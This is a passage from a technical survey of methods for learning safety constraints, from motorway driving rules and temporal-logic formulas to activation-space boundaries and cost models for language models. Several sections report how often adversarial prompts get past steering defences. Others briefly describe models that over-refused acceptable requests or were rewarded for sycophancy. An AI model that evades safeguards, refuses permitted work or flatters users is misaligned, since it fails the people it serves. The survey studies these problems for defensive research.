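- a gap of at least 18.83 metres to the cars ahead and behind in the same lane
- a distance of at least 2.02 metres from the right edge of the road and 4.42 metres from the left

After these came several longer clauses, some with nine conditions, about gaps to cars in other lanes.

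The simple limits have odd consequences if taken literally, though they look sensible. The minimum speed would forbid a car from slowing down for a traffic jam, and the minimum gap behind would put it in breach whenever another driver came too close. One of the longer clauses forbids a car from being in the right-hand lane when, in the next lane, the car behind is more than 325.83 metres away and the car ahead is more than 344.91 metres away. In effect, a car may not stay in the right-hand lane if the next lane is empty. German drivers, however, are supposed to keep right where they can. Baert and colleagues call it debatable whether the clause is desirable, since it makes the agent prefer the left or middle lane.

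They could at least find this clause by reading the formula, though it is another matter whether people reliably understand formulas of this length.

### Reading rules off a network

A neural network can also produce a readable rule if its layers correspond to parts of a formula. The network in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) learns inequalities in its first layer, joins them with "and" in its second, and joins the results with "or" in its third.

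This network needs examples of both safe and forbidden states. To find forbidden states, the researchers train an agent that ignores the constraints. They also train a second network to compress and reconstruct the states that the experts visited, so it reconstructs unfamiliar states badly. If the unconstrained agent visits a state that the second network reconstructs badly, that state is likely to be forbidden, because it is useful and yet the experts avoided it.

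In a simple navigation task, the method learned that the agent must not be where x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The overlap between this region and the true one, divided by the area that the two cover together, was 0.86. The researchers then replaced some demonstrations with runs that ignored the rule:

| Runs that broke the rule | Learned forbidden region | Overlap with the true region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
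| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

They conclude that the method works with up to 20% bad runs. That seems generous, since the boundary had already moved from 7.6 to 4.4 at that level. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. At 20%, the rule forbade more than before, and at 30% it forbade much less.

### Rules about order in time

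Temporal logic can express rules such as "stay out of the blue area until you have reached the green one", which the formulas described so far cannot, because they apply to one moment at a time. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two ways to obtain temporal logic formulas. People can write them directly or use tools that translate English, or an algorithm can learn them from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

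Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn them from good examples alone. They use *truncated linear temporal logic*, which describes runs of limited length. Its simplest statements compare one state variable with a threshold. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has five operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| next a | a holds at the next step |
| eventually a | a holds at some later step, or now |
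| always a | a holds at every step from now on |
| a until b | b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before that |
| a release b | b holds up to and including the step when a first holds, or to the end if a never does |

A *robustness* function measures how clearly a run satisfies a formula. For "the distance to red is always more than 0.2", it is the smallest distance during the run minus 0.2. A run whose smallest distance to red is 0.15 has a robustness of −0.05, and the negative value means that the run violates the formula.

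The method uses the same two-player game as Kim and colleagues, but one player now chooses a formula instead of a neural cost function. A formula's score is the share of the learner's earlier runs that violate it, but the score drops to zero if even one demonstration does. Unlike the decision tree, this method therefore cannot tolerate a single expert mistake.

Gradient descent cannot search over formulas, because replacing "always" with "until" is not a small numerical change. Cho and colleagues use a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by selecting and recombining the best. They represent each formula as a tree of operators and repeat these steps:

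1. Start with simple formulas that apply one temporal operator to one or two threshold statements, and add random variations of them.
2. Find the best thresholds for each formula with a numerical search.
3. Keep the formulas with the highest scores, after subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the formula's size.
4. Create new formulas by swapping branches between two trees, replacing or removing a branch, or inserting an operator.

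The number of possible starting formulas grows quickly with the number of state variables, from 860 for 10 variables to 4,004 for 22. Cho and colleagues therefore start with formulas about only some of the variables. The search stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every run by the learner, or after four or five generations.

The other player then trains a policy that obeys the formula. The policy has to account for which parts of the formula the agent has already satisfied, such as whether it has reached the green area. The algorithm converts the formula into a small *automaton*, a machine that tracks this progress, and adds the automaton's state to the agent's own. A violation may become certain only at the end of a run, so the algorithm gives the agent earlier feedback by assigning each state and action the average cost of the stored runs that passed through it.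 After several rounds, the algorithm picks the formula whose policy acts most like the experts.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table describes one learned formula per task. Rewards are scaled so that the expert's reward is 1.

| Task and true rule | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward |
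|---|---|---|
| Navigation: always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation: visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping: press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% | 0.97 |
| Inserting a peg: keep it touching the hole once tilted, and the gripper until it is in | 11.2% | 0.95 |

For the first task, the true formula required the agent to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until it was within 0.08 of green. The learned formula had almost the same structure, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

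These figures include only runs that obeyed the learned formula, so they measure the formula's quality and leave out the policy's failures. Those failures were common, with violation rates among all runs in the training environments reaching 32.5% on the first navigation task, though this was less than half the rate of the next-best method. When the researchers used the learned constraints in new environments, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule about the peg. Most of the violations were small, and Cho and colleagues explain that their training method treats the constraint as somewhat soft and that a single violation makes the whole run count as failed.

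The neural methods, including those of Anwar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, did much worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in the new environments. This does not show that readable constraints are better than neural ones, because these neural cost functions depended only on the current state and action and so could not have represented "until" with any amount of data. A fairer comparison would use a neural network that remembers what the agent has done or scores whole runs.

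In a final test, a real robot arm inserted a peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees, although the demonstrations had covered only tilts of up to 10 degrees in either direction. The formula from simulation needed no changes, but the robot had to learn a new policy for each hole, which took four hours. Cho and colleagues give no violation rates for these trials.

A possible next step is to let the learner ask for information that would distinguish between candidate formulas, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

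### Logic programs

A threshold rule such as "x must stay below 10.9" limits one fixed measurement. *Inductive logic programming* learns rules with variables, such as "no disc may rest on a smaller disc", which apply to any number of objects. The learner receives background facts and examples of what is true and false, then searches for a short set of rules that accounts for all the examples.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents an algorithm that infers forbidden states and actions from demonstrations and generalizes them into logical rules. As Baert (2025) explains in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, each round starts by finding the best policy under the constraints inferred so far, then uses that policy and the demonstrations to infer another forbidden state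 or action. A logic-programming system then looks for a general rule that covers the forbidden cases found so far but none of the demonstrated ones. The algorithm forbids everything the rule covers, including moves it has never considered, and starts the next round. The researchers applied the method to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and to simulated junctions, where agents learned to obey traffic lights and give priority to cars from the right.

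Such rules can conflict. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each rule a weight so that an agent can handle conflicting social norms. The weights make the rules more flexible but also more like penalties, whose proper size depends on the reward.

In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) measured how many examples it takes to recover rules exactly. A simulated robot had to build towers from blocks, with stone on the first level, brick on the second, glass on the third and wood on the fourth. One tower had to stand in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and the others directly beside it. These rules describe a correct result rather than safe behaviour, but a planner uses them as constraints.

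| Rule | Examples for exact recovery | Hand-picked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Which material belongs on each level | 40 | 13 |
| What counts as a tower | 166 | 50 |
| Where towers may stand | 37 | 14 |
| Total | 243 | 77 |

One recording of a tower can provide an example for each of the three rules, so the number of separate recordings may be much lower than the number of examples. However, the examples were generated by a program that knew the true rules, and they contained no errors and included incorrect towers. Recordings of safe experts would not normally contain such negative examples. Recovering the rules exactly from noisy recordings of safe behaviour alone would probably take more data, if it were possible at all.

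The system defined a tower recursively, as a correct block with a correct tower on top of it, so the learned rules generalised to taller towers. The demonstrations went up to only three blocks, but after the researchers supplied the rule about wood, the system could plan towers of four. A set of boxes fitted to towers of two and three blocks would have forbidden the taller ones.

### Dependence on the given features

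All these methods can only build rules from predicates or features that people supply. Borys and Stepanova chose the basic predicates, such as "is made of stone" and "is next to", and specified which three rules to learn and in what order. Their system cannot use raw continuous measurements. Cho and colleagues gave every method the features that appear in the true rules, including the distance from the edge of the peg to the hole. Their results therefore show that the algorithm can find the right combination of suitable features, but they don't show that it can discover those features itself.

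A missing feature can make a learned rule unsafe. The motorway data had no feature for the weather. If drivers go 130 km/h on dry roads and 80 km/h in heavy rain, the tree treats any speed from 80 to 130 as acceptable, even in the rain. Irrelevant features tend to make the rules too strict, because the tree may set limits on them that no expert was trying to respect. Correlated features make it even harder to tell which limits the experts were trying to respect.

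The choice of features also affects whether a rule can transfer. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) learned a separate penalty for each location, action and colour on a grid, then moved the coloured squares and the forbidden cells. An agent that started with the old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch. Its penalties for locations were out of date, but a penalty for stepping on blue squares remains useful wherever those squares are.

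Writing constraints as code would allow a much wider range of rules than a fixed list of thresholds. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model within an evolutionary search to write a reward function as a program that people can inspect and run. It learns what experts want to achieve but does not learn a separate set of safety rules.

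## Flat safety boundaries inside a language model

Thresholds, facets and logical rules need features that people can name, such as speed or the distance to a wall. Harmful text has no obvious equivalent, since no short list of measurements separates an account of how a poison works from advice on using it. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) look for the features inside the language model instead. Their method, the *Safety Polytope*, adapts the convex safe set, drawing flat boundaries around the internal states associated with safe text.

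### From activations to inequalities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in a stack of layers. The activations at one layer summarise the text so far in a form that the later layers can use. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts labelled safe or unsafe, and record its activations at one layer.
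2. Train an *encoder* that turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The hope is that each number in the new list stands for a simpler concept.
3. At the same time, train K linear inequalities on the encoded numbers.
4. While the model writes, check all K inequalities, and if one fails, adjust the activation to bring it back inside.

Each inequality is a facet, a_k · z ≤ b_k, where z is the encoded activation. The amount by which it fails is v_k(z) = a_k · z − b_k, which is positive outside the facet and negative inside. An activation counts as safe only if every v_k is zero or less, so the facets form a constraint set. In simplified form, the training loss for one text is

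$$\text{safe: } \max\big(0,\; m + \max_k v_k(z)\big), \qquad \text{unsafe: } \max\big(0,\; m - \max_k v_k(z)\big).$$

The loss for a safe text is zero when the text is inside every facet by at least a margin m. For an unsafe text, it is zero when the text is outside at least one facet by the same margin. Two further terms keep most of the encoded numbers at zero and discourage reliance on only a few facets.

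Suppose each text is encoded as two numbers, z₁ and z₂, the facets are z₁ ≤ 3 and z₂ ≤ 5, and the margin is 1. A safe text at (2.5, 1) is inside both facets but only 0.5 from the first, so its loss is 0.5. An unsafe text at (1, 7) is outside the second facet by 2, so its loss is zero. An unsafe text at (5, 1) also has zero loss, because it is outside the first facet by 2. The labels don't include the kind of harm, so nothing in the training data ties a particular facet to fraud or to violence.

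Unlike inverse constraint learning, this method uses no reward or expert. It learns from examples on both sides of the boundary, so it does not have to infer what people avoided, but someone has to collect and label harmful text. The guarantee that Lindner and colleagues proved does not apply here, because the midpoint between two safe activations is not a mixture of two texts and may not correspond to any text.

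The correction in step 4 is itself a small optimisation. As Tran and colleagues implement it, it looks for a new activation h′ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |h'_j - h_j| \;+\; \lambda \sum_k \max(0, v_k) \;+\; \omega \sum_k v_k,$$

where h is the original activation, d is its length, and each v_k is computed from h′. The first term keeps the change small, the second penalises failed inequalities, and the third, with a tiny weight, pushes the activation further inside. The inequalities are constraints in training, but here they act as penalties with a fixed weight λ. After the usual 100 small steps, an activation can still be outside a facet.

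### A less accurate detector that steered better

Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with a single neural classifier of equal size. On the model Llama2-7B, the classifier was more accurate at telling safe from unsafe, but steering with the polytope defended better against adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training.

To be accurate, a detector only has to put activations on the correct side of its boundary. Steering follows the detector's slope, which may lead to regions where the detector had no training examples. A flat facet has the same slope everywhere in the encoded space, while a neural classifier can have many small dips that lower its score without making the text safer. This difference could explain the result, but the comparison does not test it.

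The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because most of the method's learned parameters are in one network that all the facets share. On Qwen2-1.5B, the polytope with 30 facets has 25.7 million parameters. About 98% of these are in the shared encoder, which turns an activation of 1,536 values into 16,384 values, and about 2% are in the facets.

### Tests on unseen requests

Tran and colleagues later tested the polytope more strictly by training it on 320 kinds of harmful request and testing it on 80 others, whereas some earlier tests had included requests that also appeared in training. They compared it with their own method, which in this test used four neural constraints with slightly fewer parameters in total. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that succeeded, averaged over nine ways of producing them. The first three models are the ones Chen and colleagues used.

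| Model | No defence | Polytope | Neural constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

The polytope helped a great deal on three models and not at all on Llama2-7B, the model where it had outperformed the neural classifier. It gave almost no protection against prompts optimised against the defended model. Such prompts succeeded 63% to 76% of the time with the polytope and 62% to 74% without a defence. With the neural constraints, they succeeded 2% of the time on Llama2-7B but 53% on Gemma-2-9B. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about newer systems.

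Tran and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, and the two differ in how they steer as well as in the shape of their boundaries. Stronger steering did not improve the polytope's results. On Gemma-2-9B, raising λ from 1 to 20 left the success rate between 8.0% and 8.5%.

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues isolated the effect of shape. They replaced the neural network for each of their 14 constraints on categories of harmful content with a single flat boundary, keeping the same data and steering rule. They applied the flat boundaries directly to the activations, without an encoder. Harmful outputs rose from 0.86% to 2.89%. When they enforced the 14 constraints individually instead of merging them first, the figures were 1.82% with networks and 8.87% with flat boundaries. The curved boundaries therefore worked better, but the flat ones still removed most of the harmful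 outputs.

These results reverse the earlier finding that a flat-sided region steers better than a neural function. The most likely reason is that performance depends heavily on how a neural constraint is trained and enforced. Neither experiment shows whether one constraint or several is better. In the first, Tran and colleagues used four networks throughout. In the second, each single network saw examples from only one category, so it had much less data than the full set. Kim and colleagues' maze experiment has the same weakness.

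Steering with the polytope changed scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by at most 0.3 percentage points. On Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%, but three other steering methods caused almost the same drop, so the cause may be something the methods share. Chen and colleagues also found that steering made some outputs incoherent on one of their three models. The polytope also slowed Qwen2-1.5B, which took 35 seconds to produce a batch of answers without a defence, 102 seconds with the polytope and 39 seconds with the neural constraints.

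### What the facets respond to

After training, Chen and colleagues checked which facets responded to which of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. Different facets corresponded to different categories, although the training had not used the category labels. Without the encoder, the facets overlapped more in the categories they responded to.

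The chart of these results may make the match between facets and categories look neater than it is. It rescales each category's row so that the best facet scores 1, which makes every category appear to have a strong facet even if the original association was weak. The rescaled scores show which facet responds most to a category, but not how strongly it responds or whether some categories have no good detector.

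In tests with 1 to 60 facets, the defence stopped improving at about 20 to 30 facets, and accuracy levelled off at about 30 to 40. Many facets were inactive and contributed nothing to detection.

As with the convex safe set, the number of facets can differ from the number of safety rules. A single rule that keeps a robot within ten metres of its base has a circular boundary, and a polygon may need 20 sides to follow that circle closely. One flat side can also represent several rules if they all forbid movement in the same direction.

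### Two planes for each kind of harm

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category its own constraint set, trained with the category labels that Chen and colleagues had left out. Uehara, Imai and colleagues first tried planes with random starting directions on Qwen2-1.5B. The best number of planes ranged from 5 to 25 across categories. For discrimination and violence, however, each extra plane mostly duplicated an existing one. The number of planes that an unsafe text violated rose with the number available, but accuracy stayed about the same.

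They then changed the encoder to a *sparse autoencoder*, which must also be able to rebuild the original activation from a list of numbers that are mostly zero. They grouped the unsafe texts into clusters in the encoded space and started one plane from the centre of each cluster. On the newer model Qwen3.5-9B, this gave two planes for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies between 95% and 99%. Non-violent unethical behaviour needed three planes, and there were no results for sexual content.

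Uehara and colleagues may have arrived at two planes per category only because neither of their procedures could give a smaller number. They chose the number of clusters with the *silhouette score*, which measures how well separated the clusters are and so needs at least two, and their search with random starting directions also began at two. A single plane might have worked as well. Two planes for each of 14 categories would make 28, which falls within the range where Chen and colleagues' results levelled off, but this agreement means little if two was the minimum.

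The autoencoder may also contribute less to accuracy than it appears to. In a separate comparison of layers, Uehara and colleagues trained pairs of planes with random starting directions. At the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, these pairs averaged 97.2% accuracy, and the planes started from the autoencoder's clusters averaged 97.0% over the 13 categories with results. Random pairs reached 89.0% on the best layer of the older and smaller Qwen2-1.5B, so the larger model's activations may be easier to divide. On Qwen2-1.5B, the autoencoder reduced the number of planes to two for ten categories, but average accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 88.4% for the best random results. For child abuse, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 83.3%.

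Uehara and colleagues consider their findings suggestive evidence for the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Their evidence concerns only whether flat boundaries can sort labelled English text from one collection, and they did not test adversarial prompts. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes the related claim that safety has its own separate directions in a model's weights.

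Even if accuracy is high in each category, false alarms can also add up across categories, because a text has to pass all 14 sets. The random pairs of planes on Qwen3.5-9B wrongly rejected an average of 2.4% of safe texts. The combined rate for 14 such sets would range from 2.4%, if they all rejected the same safe texts, to 34%, if they all rejected different ones.

A small test on Qwen2-1.5B suggests that false alarms matter in practice. Without any added defence, the model blocked 82.4% of harmful prompts and allowed 96.5% of helpful ones. With the polytope, it blocked 84.1% of harmful prompts but allowed only 89.3% of helpful ones. The polytope check took 0.18 milliseconds and was about 330 times faster than a separate classifier that reads the text, but it blocked many more helpful prompts than the classifier did when the classifier checked the model's answers.

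### Cones instead of planes

Uehara and colleagues also tried a curved boundary that is still simple to describe. A *cone* constraint has a tip, an axis and an opening angle, and rejects any activation whose direction from the tip is within that angle of the axis. At 90 degrees, the boundary is flat. With a narrower angle, the cone can reject a wedge of activations that has safe activations on several sides, which no set of facets can do in the same space.

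Cones are harder to train. If the axis points the wrong way, the optimiser widens the angle to catch more unsafe texts, which leaves it little information about how to correct the axis. With a simpler training schedule, accuracy for the drug abuse category fell as low as 53.5% on the version of Qwen3.5-9B without instruction training. Learning the axis first, then the angle and then both together kept accuracy at 93% or above in every category.

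Cones scored only slightly higher than planes. Over the 12 categories with comparable results on the instruction-trained model, cones averaged 97.0% and planes 96.9%. When Uehara and colleagues trained one set of 36 constraints for all categories at once, cones scored 95.6% and planes 94.0%. They attribute the planes' lower score to a difference in scaling rather than to flatness. Nine of the 36 cones had also widened to 90 degrees, which made them planes.

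### Naming a constraint after the fact

A facet can be geometrically simple without being interpretable. In the Safety Polytope, each facet is a list of 16,384 weights on encoded numbers that nobody has named. An engineer can name a facet by looking at which texts violate it, but that name is a guess about what the facet detects.

Even a constraint trained on a single category may not be specific to that category. One of Tran and colleagues' networks learned only from safe and unsafe texts about copyright. Steering with it alone cut the rate of harmful outputs across all 14 categories from 22.77% to 5.71%. Only 80 of the 1,120 test prompts were about copyright, so blocking every harmful answer to them would have lowered the rate by at most 7.1 percentage points, but the network lowered it by 17. The best single network, trained on defamation, lowered the rate to 2.95%.

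One explanation is that these networks detect something common to many kinds of harm, such as whether the model is complying with a request it would normally refuse. Another is that the steering was so strong that it disrupted most answers. Tran and colleagues used the highest strength they had tried elsewhere. At that strength, constraints trained on other data made the same model refuse 77% of harmless prompts, up from 28%, and cut its MMLU score from 56% to 38%. The category experiment measured only harmful outputs, so its results fit either explanation.

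Merging the 14 networks further weakens the link between a constraint's name and its effect. A setting controls how much the merged function concentrates on the constraint failing worst. The lowest rates of harmful output, around 0.7% to 0.9%, came from settings that hardly concentrate at all, while settings that concentrated on the worst failure left rates of 7.6% to 9.0%. With hardly any concentration, the merged function is close to the average of the 14 scores minus a large safety margin, so a correction triggered by one category acts on all of them.

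An engineer who wants to allow discussion of copyrighted text might therefore switch off the "copyright" constraint and unknowingly weaken protection against fraud or violence. To test whether a constraint's name is accurate, she would have to switch the constraint off, measure harmful outputs in every category, and check that only the named category had changed.

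## Written principles and cost models for language models

Developers commonly teach a language model what counts as harmful by collecting judgements of its answers. These judgements are usually *preference labels*, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model chose as better. Developers can use the labels to train a *cost model*, a network that gives each answer a single number for harm. They can also turn the labels into a list of written principles, such as "choose the answer that does not encourage crime".

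### What a preference label adds

Unlike a demonstration, a preference label includes a rejected answer, which gives the learner a direct example of something worse. The labeler does not have to be able to write a good answer, and nobody has to know the reward.

However, knowing which of two answers is more harmful does not show whether either is safe, since both may be dangerous or both harmless. The standard statistical model of comparisons gives each answer y a harm score C(y) and takes the probability that people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂ to be σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)), where σ turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine which scores are too high. Determining that requires a second kind of label, which marks a single answer as safe or unsafe.

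### One cost for 14 kinds of harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected both kinds of label. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, and the other labels trained the cost model C. For a pair in which people judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the training loss is

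$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big),$$

where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above the cost of the other. The remaining terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary. The loss ignores the harm categories, so a cost of 3 could mean fraud or violence.

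The language model then learns to earn as much reward as it can within a limit on cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to cost zero or less. Under that hard constraint, one cost model could replace 14 without changing what the constraint allows. But training cannot guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead, with a margin d that the designer chooses:

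$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If the limit d is zero, a model that gives nine harmless answers costing −2 each can also give one costing 10 and stay within the limit. The limit also covers all 14 categories together, so a model could meet it even if nearly all its harmful answers fell into one category.

The method nevertheless cut the share of answers that people judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training on a small model, Alpaca-7B. Adjusting the weight on the cost during training worked better than any of seven fixed weights. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, harm fell much less, which suggests that the rankings contain useful information beyond the safety labels. Crowdworkers also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and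 safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

Later work has mostly changed how training enforces the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes. None of these methods splits the cost by category, so they don't show whether 14 cost models with 14 limits would do better. The closest evidence is BarrierSteer's improvement with 14 networks, but that method steers a model's activations instead of retraining it.

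### From judgements to a short list

*Constitutional AI* is a training method in which a language model judges answers according to written principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction. They start with preference labels and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

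1. Show a language model one pair of answers and the human choice, and ask for rules that could explain it. Repeat for every pair.
2. Group rules with similar wording or meaning.
3. Keep one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. Ask a model to apply each remaining rule to every pair. A rule can favour either answer or be irrelevant.
5. Discard rules that do not help to reproduce the human choices and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the top few, usually five.

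Findeis and colleagues tested each list of principles by giving it to a judge model and counting how often the judge agreed with people on new pairs of answers. They learned each list from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a public collection of human preferences, and tested it on 65 others. They also repeated the test with every label reversed, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one.

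| Judge | Agreement, original labels | Agreement, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a list | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o with the learned list | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same lists | 67.4% | 39.5% |
| Small reward model tuned on the same pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |

The list did not help GPT-4o on the original labels, because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so the 68.5% figure is not evidence that the list captures the annotators' reasons. The list made a large difference on the reversed labels, but this test is easier than it looks, since simply reversing GPT-4o's own choices gave 72.3% agreement, more than the list did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's usual preferences may make it go against those preferences in general, even on pairs that the principles do not cover.

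The list beat the tuned reward model on the reversed labels, and with 324 training pairs it still led by 61.5% to 50.0%. But these datasets are very small for a reward model, and Findeis and colleagues expect that one trained on extensive data might do better.

Very different lists of principles can score about equally well. On the original labels, the best of six lists scored 72.3% and favoured redundant information, detail, problem-solving, consistent category names and practical examples. The worst scored 63.1%, a difference of six pairs out of 65, and favoured a neutral tone, correct spelling, personal experience, problem-solving and consistent formatting. Only problem-solving appears on both lists in the same words. A high score therefore does not show that annotators used the principles on the list, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge.

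The lists can still reveal unintended preferences in the data. Probably nobody asked annotators to reward redundancy, but a reward model trained on the same labels might also learn to reward it, and that would be much harder to notice in the model than in a list.

The 10% threshold is a more serious problem for safety. A rule against helping someone build a weapon may matter in very few ordinary conversations, so the algorithm would discard it however well it predicted the judgements. A lower threshold would keep such rules, but there would be little data to test them. In one test, the principle "assigns sole blame without context" matched 80% of the human choices it applied to, but it applied to only about five of 648 pairs. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting labels on harmful requests. When Findeis and colleagues learned lists from 100 harmlessness judgements, every list included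 principles against promoting illegal acts.

### Written propositions with fitted weights

People can also write the rules and let an algorithm decide how much each should count. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, do this at OpenAI. They write short yes-or-no *propositions*, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". For each proposition i, a grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that it is true of an answer. The total reward is

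$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The weights wᵢ come from artificial comparisons between answers. For example, if the policy calls for a refusal, a polite refusal should rank above a judgmental one, and both should rank above an answer with forbidden content. A language model writes answers of each kind, and the algorithm fits the weights so that the better answer in each pair scores at least one point more. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 answers, to check and improve the grader's instructions.

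The weighted propositions act as penalties, with no separate budget, so a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh them.

Human evaluators compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

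Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, and the model trained on human labels scores 91.7. This score treats needless refusals and harmful answers as equally bad. A developer who cares more about harmful answers might prefer the model trained on human labels, which gave no harmful answers in this test.

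Problems can also stay hidden in a reward model. The first model trained on the human labels refused every acceptable request in the evaluation, because the reward model had seen too few examples teaching it that refusing such requests was bad. The team discovered this only after training and had to repair the data. The rules directly lower the score of a needless refusal.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, apply the same idea on a larger scale. They use a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude into 329 separately scored items, of which they use 89. They then have the model they are about to train rank answers according to the constitution, and fit the weights to those rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy.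 Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. The trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

Readable items can also keep some biases out of a model. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels about job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with the weighted items changed little. The items could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not which group it favoured, so no set of weights could directly reward the stereotype. The same restriction is a disadvantage if the list omits a real safety rule, because reweighting cannot add it.

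### Rubrics learned from preferences

A *rubric* is a set of criteria for grading an answer. Several recent methods learn rubrics from preference labels, partly because ordinary reward models can be fragile. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some reward models falls from above 90% on easy pairs of answers to below 50% on hard pairs, where the answers differ only subtly.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ask a language model which criteria distinguish the better answer in a pair from the worse one, instead of asking what a good answer looks like in general. The criteria go into a shared bank. For a prompt x, the algorithm scores a pair of answers as

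$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i,$$

where zᵢ shows which answer criterion i favours and how clearly, wᵢ is the criterion's overall importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt, which is zero for most criteria. The algorithm then looks for pairs that it ranks wrongly or only just correctly, generates more near misses of the same kind, and adds criteria that separate them. It removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful, and applies the six most important ones to each new prompt.

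They tested the rubrics on RubricBench, a collection of pairs chosen for superficial features that often mislead judges. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked as people did.

| Method | All pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model (8 billion parameters) | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, rubrics it writes itself | 59.0% | 48.8% |
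| GPT-OSS-120B, learned rubrics | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, rubrics written by people | 83.1% | 92.5% |

The comparison with the ordinary reward model gives the rubrics an advantage, because the model that applies them is about 15 times larger. But size cannot explain the whole result. Without the learned rubrics, the same larger model did worse than the reward model, so the quality of the criteria also matters.

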